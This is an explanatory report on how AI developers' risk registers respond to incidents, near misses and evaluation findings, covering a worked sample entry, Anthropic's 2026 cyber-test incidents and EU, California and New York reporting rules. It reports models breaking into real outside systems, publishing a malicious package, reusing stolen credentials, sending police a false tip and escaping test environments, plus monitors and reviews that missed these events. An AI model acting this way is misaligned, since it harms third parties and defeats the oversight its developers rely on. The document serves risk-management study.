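# Whether incidents, near misses and evaluation results update AI developers' risk registers

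## What a risk register is and what should change it

A risk register is a list that an organisation maintains of the risks it has identified. Each entry gives the risk's score, its owner, the controls meant to contain it and a review date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science written with guidance from over 100 experts, defines a register as a repository of risks and their prioritisation, owners and mitigation plans. It describes registers as relatively common in many industries, including cybersecurity, and says organisations sometimes use them to meet regulatory requirements.

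The companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, keep learning about the risks of those models. Testers find that a model can do something dangerous, outsiders report misuse, and staff catch a model doing something nobody asked for. Each discovery is a reason to review the risk register. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), a proposal for bringing risk practice from other industries to AI developers, calls for a "continuously up-to-date" register in which any employee can look up the status of a risk. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether developers revise their entries, because developers almost never publish them.

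### One entry, filled in

The entry below is invented. It concerns an AI agent, which is a model that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps without a person directing each one. This agent writes and runs code inside the developer's own systems.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A coding agent with access to live databases deletes customer data |
| Cause | The agent misjudges the limits of its task |
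| Likelihood before controls | 4 out of 5 (several times a year) |
| Severity | 4 out of 5 (customers lose data for good) |
| Controls | A person must approve every deletion |
| Assumptions | About one out-of-scope attempt a quarter; reviewers stop 19 in 20 |
| Residual risk | Likelihood 2 (once in five years) × severity 4 = 8 |
| Owner | Head of infrastructure |
| Last review | 2 March 2026 |
| Linked evidence | Agent test report, February 2026; reviewer drill, January 2026 |

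Inherent risk is the risk before controls, here 4 × 4 = 16, and residual risk is what remains after them. The difference between the two depends on the assumptions. Four attempts a year with no reviewer would mean four losses a year. If reviewers stop 19 in 20 attempts, the expected number of losses falls to 4 × 1/20 = 0.2 a year, or one every five years, and the likelihood score drops from 4 to 2. The severity score stays the same because reviewers do not reduce the harm once data is lost.

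Multiplying two five-point scores is convenient but crude. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, warn that numerical scores can compress uncertainty and give a false sense of precision, particularly when people use them to compare risks from different domains. Scores are still useful because writing down likelihood and impact helps an organisation prioritise and communicate its responses, as Quinn, Ivy and colleagues (2025) explain in *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management*, guidance from the US standards institute NIST.

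Real registers vary widely in how much information they contain. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) includes an illustrative register with columns for each risk's description, rating, trend and date of last assessment. Misuse of a model's offensive cyber capabilities for a catastrophic attack is rated 15, with a rising trend and a last assessment in the fourth quarter of 2025. The risk that a dangerous-capability test misses a material capability is rated 10, also with a rising trend, but has a dash in place of the date. These four columns are enough to decide what to audit first, but not to work out why a rating is rising.

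A reader needs the lower half of the sample entry for that. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* proposes that each entry include key risk indicators (measurable proxies for the risk) and key control indicators (measures of how well the controls work), and state the level of control indicator required at each level of risk indicator. In the sample, these indicators are the number of out-of-scope attempts and the share that reviewers stop. Ziosi and colleagues add that a register should document each risk's scope and assumptions, the method that identified it, and versioned changes over time, so that someone can trace and audit it. Stated assumptions are especially useful because a later event can contradict them, whereas no event can contradict a score of "8" recorded on its own.

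Guidance differs on which risks belong in a register. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for organisations that use AI agents, suggests keeping only risks supported by academic research or industry cases, as one way to limit the very long list that brainstorming can produce. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, guidance from the University of California, Berkeley, by contrast advise developers to track important risks even when nobody can yet measure them, if necessary in qualitative terms only, and suggest using a register to do so. The Berkeley advice seems to suit frontier companies better, because their staff may be the first to see a new kind of failure. A rule requiring published support would keep that failure off the register until it had happened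 elsewhere.

### Incidents, near misses and evaluation findings

Three kinds of discovery should send someone back to the register.

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted on real systems without authorisation. It would be an incident if the agent in the sample entry deleted a live customer table unrelated to its task. People can also cause incidents by misusing AI. Bengio and colleagues cite security analyses by AI companies indicating that malicious actors and state-associated groups use AI tools to assist in cyber operations.

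A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, either because a control stopped it or by luck. If the agent asks to delete the table and the reviewer refuses, the control worked. If the reviewer approves the request without reading it, but the company had stopped using the table the day before, luck prevented the harm. Customers are unharmed in both cases, but only the second gives the company a reason to doubt its reviewers.

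A reporting system can easily exclude near misses by defining incidents too narrowly. Bengio and colleagues describe incident reporting as documenting and sharing cases in which AI "has caused direct or indirect harm", and a company that collected only such cases would never record the refused deletion. Barrett and colleagues explicitly include near misses. They ask whether a developer has procedures for identifying, analysing, tracking and sharing them, and whether it monitors public sources such as the AI Incident Database for near misses on other organisations' systems. They recommend that firms building on a developer's model report high-impact near misses to the developer. They also pass on NIST's advice to test systems under conditions similar to past incidents and near misses.

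An evaluation finding is a risk-relevant result from capability tests, alignment tests or red-teaming, in which people act as adversaries to search for weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues report the clearest recent case. In 2025, several companies released new models with additional safeguards because testing before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. There had been no incident or near miss, but the results changed how confident the companies were that the risk was low, and a register entry can record that confidence.

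Evaluation results are harder to enter in a risk register than incidents. A capability test measures what a model can do, but Ziosi and colleagues point out that this is not enough to establish risk, because likelihood also depends on who has access to the model, what they want and what other obstacles they face. They find little guidance on how to carry test results into a wider model of the risk, so turning a result into a score takes a good deal of judgement. A reassuring result is also weak grounds for lowering a score. Bengio and colleagues caution that a red team's failure to find a problem does not mean the risk is low, and that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

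### From event to entry

In the example of the refused deletion, now dated 14 May 2026, the reviewer notices that the request has nothing to do with the agent's task. She records the time, the model version, what the agent tried to do and what stopped it. A safety team classifies the event as an ordinary bug, a near miss or an incident, and judges how bad it could have been. The team then looks for the register entry whose hazard and cause fit the event, and decides whether to change the entry's likelihood, its severity or the confidence in either. The entry's owner acts on that decision, perhaps by narrowing the agent's access. Some weeks later, someone checks that the action took place and that the entry reflects it.

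The event can be lost at any of these points. A reviewer may refuse the request and take no further action, or an engineer may log it in a bug tracker that the risk team never opens. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* notes that senior management may also receive only a small fraction of the information relevant to its risk decisions when managers at each level have incentives to pass on good news. Developers can partly address these problems by deciding beforehand which events will reopen an entry. Barrett and colleagues advise building these trigger events into the register. Their examples include a control that does not work as expected, a capability that arrives earlier than planned and a near miss in a critical system.

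The scoring step should end with a disposition, which is the recorded decision on the event. Any of three forms is acceptable.

The team may open a new entry. Suppose that while looking into the deletion request, the team finds that the agent has been copying customer records into a log that outside contractors can read. No existing entry covers disclosure, and adding this hazard to the deletion entry would give it the wrong controls and probably the wrong owner.

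The developer may rescore an existing entry. Suppose the near miss prompts a new drill that mixes harmless test requests in with real ones, and reviewers stop only three in four of the tests. With four attempts a year, the expected number of losses becomes 4 × 1/4 = 1 a year, residual likelihood rises from 2 to 3, and the score rises from 8 to 12. The reviewers caught the original request, so the higher score comes from the drill, which showed that they stop a smaller share of such requests than the register had assumed.

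The team may instead leave the entry unchanged and record why. A score is a forecast, and the sample entry already forecasts about one attempt a quarter. If attempts arrive independently at that average rate, the chance of at least one in any quarter is about 63 per cent, so a single refused request is almost no evidence against the forecast. The chance of three or more is about 8 per cent, so that many would start to cast doubt on it. A rule that every event must raise a score would ignore this difference and give owners a reason to discourage reports.

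"No change" is the decision that takes the least effort to reach and is the easiest to abuse. Unless the team writes down its reason, a later reader cannot tell whether it considered the event or nobody looked at it. A useful record names the event, the register entry, the assumption the team checked against the event, the person who decided and the date. Barrett and colleagues similarly advise developers to document the options they considered for controls and the reasons for their choices.

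### What outsiders can see instead

Instead of the register, the public sees three kinds of document. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tracks and what each level of risk requires, so it resembles a register's scoring rules without the entries. A system card reports how the developer trained and tested a particular model, and holds some of the evidence that an entry might link to. A risk report, a periodic published assessment of the catastrophic risks from a developer's models, comes closest to a set of scored entries. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* recommends that a developer write one whenever it deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and explain in it why the model is safe to deploy. Such a report still differs from a register, because it argues for safety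 on a given date rather than keeping a running log of what the company has learned.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for something closer to a register. Under one of its measures, as summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), which compares developers' frameworks with the Code, signatories compile a list of identified systemic risks.

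Readers can compare two editions of a public document to see whether a rating changed, and sometimes the developer names the event or test that changed it. A framework can also include a rule for near misses. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer partial credit for a provision under which near misses prompt wider monitoring of other risk domains. The developer still scores only 25 per cent for identifying new risks after deployment, and the assessors wanted it to look for near misses actively. The provision shows that the developer has such a rule, but not whether anyone has ever applied it.

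These documents leave out much of what a register would hold. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026) describes how a company handles a concern about a model's capabilities. Staff compare the concern with a threshold, test for it, design safeguards and review the result, and the developer then chooses what to publish. Some of this selection is sensible. Barrett and colleagues accept that developers can responsibly keep details such as security vulnerabilities out of public materials, especially if auditors can see them.

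Bengio and colleagues also found that most frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, advanced cyber capabilities and advanced autonomous behaviour, so an ordinary entry about an agent and a customer database might have no public counterpart. The published scales are coarse too. OpenAI's framework, as Bengio and colleagues summarise it, has two levels, High and Critical, and a risk could grow considerably without crossing from one to the other. Outsiders would probably not see the sample entry's rise from 8 to 12, and they would be even less likely to see a decision to change nothing.

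A published change that cites a particular event is fairly good evidence that the event altered the developer's assessment, although it doesn't show when the developer made the decision. The absence of a published change is weak evidence, because the register may be stale, the developer may have carefully decided to keep the score, or it may have changed the score without publishing it. Bengio and colleagues similarly note that outside assessments of compliance with the frameworks remain limited, partly because public information is scarce and no standardised external audits exist.

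Outside bodies occasionally get more access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models. METR could state that, except where its report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers of a system card seldom have such an assurance from anyone but the developer. But METR assessed the risk from misaligned agents inside these companies over a four-week window, which is a different question from whether an event in one month had changed a risk register entry by the next.

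## How developers find, record and sort incidents and near misses

A developer cannot update its risk register in response to an incident it has not noticed, however good its update procedures are. Between January and July 2026, Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of outside organisations in four incidents during testing. Anthropic learned of three of them on 24 July, but did not learn of the fourth, which happened in January, until August.

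### How Anthropic found its four incidents

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. An outside company, Irregular, built the exercises. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but the environment had an open connection. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), this came from a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither knew about the connection.

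In four runs of one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name matched the fictional target's, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public repository of Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then concluded the target was real and stopped. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task.

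On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The disclosure led Anthropic to start searching its own transcripts, the logs of what each model wrote and did, on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, after seeing signs that Claude might have reached the internet. The search covered 141,006 runs, and by 24 July Anthropic had found three incidents across six runs, or about one run in 23,500. It notified Irregular and began contacting the affected organisations on 27 July, and published its account on 30 July.

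A two-day search found incidents that had gone unnoticed, some since April. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, explains why they were missed. The company had built up its monitoring of AI agents used by its own staff, but this work left out evaluations, especially third-party ones. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran. For the rest, it generally ran automated reviews of a sample of the transcripts afterwards.

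Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. Anthropic does not give the size of its sample. If it had been a random tenth of all runs, the chance of including at least one of the six runs would have been 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47 per cent. The Mythos 5 incident took place in a single run, which would have had only a 10 per cent chance of being included. The reviewing system would still have had to recognise what the transcript showed.

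Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had detected the activity, so neither had raised the alarm. PyPI's security systems automatically removed the malicious package in less than an hour, but this did not lead Anthropic to the incident. By contrast, Hugging Face detected the OpenAI agents itself, as noted in a press report filed in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures.

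Anthropic's first search was also incomplete. The company used an AI agent to search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly, and the agent missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across these runs in August while assembling transcripts for METR, which had not yet started its independent review. This led them to the January incident, which Anthropic disclosed on 9 September.

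Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as before. The larger set included many non-cyber evaluations, training environments and the logs of subagents (agents that another agent sets to work). A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and Claude reviewed those in a second pass. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

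Finding the known cases again shows that the search can detect events like them, but it is weaker evidence that the search would detect kinds of events nobody had in mind when designing it. Less severe events were still coming to light weeks later. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had used a web form to send the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic discovered this on 28 September, according to a police department statement quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The department called the delay "unacceptable".

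| Event | Happened | Anthropic found it | Delay | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Opus 4.6 breaks into third-party systems | January 2026 | August 2026 | About 7 months | 9 September |
| Earliest of the three incidents found in July | April 2026 | 24 July 2026 | About 3 months | 30 July |
| Haiku 4.5 sends a false tip to police | 18 July 2026 | 28 September 2026 | 72 days | 9 October |

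In July, Anthropic took six days to go from discovering the event to publishing it. Measuring responsiveness from discovery would make the company look very quick, but would leave out the three months in which nobody knew about the event. Those months matter at least as much for judging whether a register is current, because an entry on test containment could have passed every scheduled review between April and July while the control it relied on was failing.

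### How the stated cause decides which entry reopens

Once a developer knows about an event, it has to decide what kind of event it was. That decision determines who receives the report and which register entry they look at. Anthropic changed one such decision within six weeks.

On 30 July Anthropic described the three incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (the match between what a model does and what its developers intend). It reasoned that the prompt had told the models they were offline, so they treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. On 31 August it attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security together with two alignment problems. By 9 September it was calling the two problems biased reasoning, where a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and recklessness, where a model keeps pursuing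 its task even when this could cause harm.

The change came from experiments. Anthropic's July account had relied on the models' chains of thought, the reasoning they produce before acting, in which Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Researchers then restarted the model from points within the incident and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Researchers also showed fresh copies of the model single pieces of evidence from the incident without the preceding context, and these copies were much more likely to interpret them as signs of a real system.

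In July, Anthropic said there were grounds for cautious optimism because the internal research model, the newest of the three, had stopped its attack. Researchers later used the same technique to rerun the episode from various points, and the model continued attacking in most of the reruns. Anthropic now says that the stop may have been luck.

A separate case also counts against a purely operational explanation. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own cyber testing. Anthropic notes that the institute had given the model internet access on purpose, so a connection left open by mistake cannot explain the incident, though recklessness could.

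In a third reading, The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* places the problem in the evaluation supply chain, because one partner built all the exercises in which the four incidents happened. Anthropic also admits that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

The entries in this table are hypothetical, but they show how far apart the labels would send the same report.

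| Stated cause | Entry it would reopen | Assumption that the incidents contradict |
|---|---|---|
| Operational failure | A model under test reaches outside systems | Test environments are offline when the prompt says so |
| Supplier failure | An evaluation partner runs a model unsafely | Partners check isolation before a test begins |
| Biased reasoning and recklessness | A model takes harmful actions to finish its task | Models stop when evidence shows that a target is real |
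| Weak pre-release audits | Testing fails to reveal a dangerous behaviour | Audits would surface misconduct this serious |

Each entry would probably have a different owner and certainly need different controls. The operational label leads to better network isolation. The supplier label leads to conditions on partners. Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to practices that include verifying isolation before every evaluation. Under either label, the people who train the models have little reason to look at their own work.

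Anthropic reviewed how it had trained Mythos 5 and found that it had produced two versions of the model. Only one had trained on some early exercises that rewarded it for accepting failure instead of forcing its way past an obstacle. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, though within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now thinks leaving out the exercises was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

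Anthropic also built new tests modelled on the incidents. In 150 runs of a simulated exercise that the model could not solve within its permitted scope, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic warns that these rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Still, the difference between models is the kind of evidence that a risk register entry on reckless behaviour needs, and repairing a firewall would not have revealed it.

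The operational label is adequate for these four incidents, since Anthropic believes none would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended. But it doesn't address the risk from a model that has internet access for legitimate reasons, as in the institute's tests and much ordinary agent use. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing the model to carry out a cyberattack and the usual safeguards are running. Developers should reopen every register entry whose assumptions the event contradicts, without first trying to identify a single cause.

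The cause also affects whether the developer needs a new entry. Anthropic says it had described milder forms of both behaviours in earlier system cards. For example, Claude Fable 5 had convinced itself to fix prices in a business test, and Claude Mythos Preview had searched for user credentials. Anthropic concludes that the incidents were not a new kind of misalignment but did change its view of how severe the consequences could be. In a register, that would mean raising the severity of an existing entry.

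The episode suggests that a developer should record the first stated cause as provisional. Anthropic published a cause six days after finding the incidents, which served the affected parties and the public well, and revised it 41 days later. It now accepts that what Claude said did not justify such strong claims about what Claude believed. If a team had routed the July report to the containment entry and closed it, the team would have needed a way to route the September findings to the alignment entry.

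METR's investigation may change the account of the incidents again. Its agreement with Anthropic gives it wide access to transcripts and staff for eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR does not appear to have published findings on the four incidents by early November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that METR's 5 November report on how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own research is separate from this investigation. METR's earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the risk report that Anthropic wrote in August, so it is not an independent check on what caused the incidents.

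### More events than people can read

Developers can study four incidents one by one, but far more events might deserve review. In *Scoop*, an Axios report that relies on unnamed sources, Mills (2026) writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers are investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The cases include escapes from test environments and attempts, some unsuccessful, to get past guardrails. Most are not known to have caused harm in the real world.

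Some of the cases in that figure come from exercises in which testers were trying to make the model misbehave, and an escape attempt there is an evaluation finding, not an incident. The count also depends on how much testing a company does. According to the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which Mills cites, the model tried to escape in 1.5 per cent of runs of a test it could solve only by escaping. A million runs at that rate would produce 15,000 attempts. A company that tested twice as much would find twice as many attempts without its models being any more dangerous, so a register should record rates alongside totals.

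Anthropic's first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts, too many for people to read. At one minute per transcript, the job would take about 153,000 hours, or more than 75 years of full-time work for one person, so Anthropic gave the second pass to Claude. But automated review also makes errors. When Anthropic tested part of its existing offline monitoring on the three July incidents, it concluded that the monitor would have flagged two and probably missed the Mythos 5 case, which Anthropic considers the most worrying.

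People also make errors, particularly when they have many flags to clear. Anthropic found that staff had dismissed some correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. In risk-register terms, each dismissal was a "no change" decision, though the person who made it may not have thought of it as a decision about risk. Anthropic says it is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

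The company faces a similar backlog in its search for software flaws. Under Project Glasswing, it gives security researchers access to its models to find vulnerabilities in other people's code. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that by 8 October the company had more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities and had manually reviewed about 6,000. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used cURL software, received 45 reports through the project. Of the 34 he had analysed, 19 described no vulnerability. These are flaws in code rather than incidents, but they suggest how a backlog can form when machines generate reports faster than people can check them.

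Developers can sort events into groups and make a decision about each group. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, does this with a batch of less serious events, using four categories: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, reaching data behind a token or a fee, and getting around limits on a web-fetching tool. Grouping suits a risk register because each entry describes a type of event rather than a single occurrence. However, judging a group by its average event can hide how serious the worst one was.

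The false police tip shows how that could happen. Anthropic ranks all four categories as significantly less severe, "from an alignment and security perspective", than the earlier incidents, and says that the real-world impact of the cases found so far was minimal. On the facts known about the tip, that seems right. The police system flagged it as spam and nobody forwarded it to the department's Real-Time Crime Center. But the police objected that an AI system had presented invented information as though it came from a person who knew about a killing. If the filter had let the tip through, it could have sent detectives after the wrong person. The event's actual severity was low but its potential severity was fairly high, and a sorting scheme that records only actual severity would treat it like an unwanted form submission. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку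 по делу об убийстве*, citing Bloomberg, describes 20 incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's agents filed with the US State Department, which appear to belong to the same category.

OpenAI has also struggled with this work. In late September it was dealing with several disclosures, including a breach of an Australian government website and a leak of 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users. Mills reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company's review of its agents' activity had "not been as fast as we would have liked".

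### What comes in from outside

Developers can also learn from events on other companies' systems, and in 2026 the most productive source was disclosure by a rival. OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to start its search within two days, and Anthropic then urged other developers to do similar reviews. METR also scanned its own evaluations and reported in a security update at the end of August that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties (METR, 2026). These disclosures work because they tell other developers what to look for. But they are voluntary, and when a company doesn't disclose an incident, other developers aren't prompted to search for similar ones.

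Testers and watchdogs outside the companies supply some reports, including the UK institute's August case. The Insider reports that Transluce, an independent research laboratory, spotted a failed and rather crude attack on the US Department of Education's website by agents presumably linked to OpenAI. The attack, which came to light only through outside monitoring, did no known damage.

Public databases record events after they become public knowledge. The AI Incident Database's *Claude Mythos 5* dates the PyPI case to 30 July 2026, the day Anthropic disclosed it, so using that date to calculate how long discovery took would give zero. Other developers can learn about a type of failure from the database, but the company whose model failed will normally know already.

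The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that labels events as incidents or hazards and summarises them with AI. Hazards can include events that have not yet hurt anyone. OECD's *Anthropic Faces Security Scrutiny After Claude Code and Mythos AI Leaks* (2026) covers two accidental leaks and states that no direct harm had occurred. But a short summary can leave readers with only an early explanation. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), dated 1 September, attributes the test incidents to misconfigured environments and does not mention the two alignment problems that Anthropic had named the day before. A developer that relied on this summary would check its network settings but leave its risk register entry on model behaviour unchanged.

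Near misses are mostly absent from these channels. A database that relies on press coverage tends to miss a refused request or a blocked connection, because there is no victim to complain and often only the developer's own logs record the event. Government requirements can have the same gap. The Insider reports that in October the Trump administration told AI companies to notify those affected by their models' actions and to fix the problems. When a near miss affects nobody, the company has no one to notify. Publishing near misses also harms a company's reputation, while the benefit goes mainly to competitors, who can check their own systems.

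Some organisations publish their near misses. METR described two attacks on its own systems, which it called near misses. In March, attackers stole a key for using public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May, other attackers probed its public-facing infrastructure and tried but failed to reach internal data through an access point that METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes that they obtained no sensitive information, and it increased its security spending in response. These were attacks by people, not failures of an AI agent, but METR's account includes the weakness, the attempt, the outcome and the response, which another organisation would need to check the entry in its own risk register.

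Anthropic has disclosed something similar in much less detail. While its evaluations were paused, Anthropic ran automated monitors over recent internal tests and found various misconfigurations in its sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain a model. Models had used these misconfigurations but had not compromised any outside system. At least some of these cases were probably near misses, and they happened in environments that Anthropic controlled. Its account leaves out how many misconfigurations there were, how long they had existed and whether a second control or luck had prevented a breach, so another developer could not use it to rescore its own risks.

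## Rules for reopening a risk entry, and how to measure staleness

Once a developer has found and classified an event, someone has to reopen the register entry it affects. Two kinds of rule can prompt this: a calendar review, which reopens an entry after a fixed interval whatever has happened in the meantime, and an event trigger, which reopens it when a preset condition is met.

The company last reviewed the sample entry on the database agent on 2 March 2026, and the reviewer refused the agent's deletion request on 14 May. If the company reviews its entries every six months, nobody has to look at this one again until 2 September, 111 days after the refusal. A near-miss trigger with a two-week limit would have reopened it by 28 May.

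A trigger fails if nobody notices the event, and it can also prompt needless reviews. Suppose the sample entry reopens whenever the agent makes three or more out-of-scope attempts in a quarter. Even if the forecast of one a quarter is right, that will happen by chance in about 8 per cent of quarters, so a register with 50 such entries would produce about four needless reviews every quarter. A developer needs calendar reviews as well as triggers, because no single event reveals a slow change such as growth in the number of staff using the agent.

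### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

The safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed triggers of any of the legal texts. *AI Act Documents* explains that the Code is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. The Code sets separate duties for a developer's overall policy, its assessment of each model and its handling of individual incidents.

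Developers that sign the Code must assess their policy, the safety framework, every 12 months, or sooner if they have "reasonable grounds to believe" that its adequacy, or their adherence to it, "has been or will be materially undermined". The Code's examples of such grounds include serious incidents and near misses. These events can involve the developer's own models or similar models from other companies, but they must be likely to indicate that the risk from at least one of the developer's models is unacceptable. After the assessment, the developer updates the framework as appropriate "without undue delay". Every update needs a version number, a date and a changelog that explains how and why the text changed.

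The assessment of each model goes into a Model Report, in which the developer explains to the regulator, the European AI Office, why it considers the model's risks acceptable. The developer must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that justification. The listed examples again include near misses, but without the condition about unacceptable risk. They also include changes in a model's capabilities or use, and advances in testing that cast doubt on earlier results.

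Of the requirements in these laws and codes, a Model Report update comes closest to a duty to reopen a register entry. The developer has to repeat the full process of identifying risks, analysing them and deciding whether they are acceptable, but it can keep any parts that still hold and does not have to reach a different conclusion. The process starts with a list of risks that draws partly on near misses, so a near miss could lead to a new entry as well as a revised one.

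The Code sets no fixed deadline for updates triggered by an event, but the developer should finish them within "a reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of the grounds. For its most capable models, the developer must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months. It can skip the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed. These exceptions apply only to the six-monthly update, so an alarming near miss can still trigger an update even if the model has not changed.

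The developer itself judges whether an event has "materially" undermined the case for a model's safety, and a single refused request rarely would. But the Code requires developers to keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments and to supply them to the AI Office on request. A developer that decided a near miss was immaterial should therefore be able to produce that decision, if it treated it as a key one.

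Reports of serious incidents have exact deadlines. The developer must send an initial report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment or for a breach of fundamental rights. The period also starts when the developer suspects with reasonable likelihood that the model caused the event. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

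The Code's definition of "resolved" connects these reports to the risk assessment. An incident is resolved only when the developer has adopted measures to repair the harm, where possible, and "to assess and mitigate systemic risks related to it". Near misses lack this connection because the Code does not require a report on a near miss by itself. An incident report includes data on near misses only where they form a pattern that the developer can reasonably link to a serious incident.

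### What California and New York require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives much more attention to disclosure. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, which are those that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a safety framework, review it at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

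The framework has to describe how the developer approaches revisiting and updating it, "including any criteria that trigger updates". "Any" means there may be none, so a developer could comply with a yearly review and no event triggers.

Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Three of the four categories of critical safety incident require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Some near misses could fit that category, but most would not. The four break-ins by Anthropic's models probably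 fall outside all four categories. Nobody has reported an injury or damage on the scale of a catastrophe, and the models were attacking other organisations' systems, not deceiving Anthropic.

The incident rules do not require the developer to revise its risk assessment. The same law also requires developers to send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. That duty does not require a revision either, so a developer whose assessment has not changed can send much the same summary again.

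California law can still make an update trigger binding indirectly. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer that violates its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can pursue. If the framework promises to reassess a risk within 30 days of a near miss, a developer that ignored the near miss would break the law. The penalty gives the promise some force, but it also gives a cautious legal department a reason to leave the promise out of the framework.

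New York's RAISE Act resembles the California law. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' requirements for frameworks and transparency reports as identical, but the wording in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) is a little stricter. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle updates, and the state must agree to any alternative to quarterly summaries. Both laws include a yearly review and refer to "any criteria that trigger updates".

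The larger difference is in incident reporting. New York allows 72 hours, starting when the developer either determines that a critical safety incident has occurred or learns enough to establish "a reasonable belief" that one has. California's 15 days start at discovery, which leaves a company more room to argue that it had not discovered an incident until it finished classifying it. The New York rule still requires only a report, so a developer could file on time in both states without changing the relevant entry in its risk register.

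### What developers have promised

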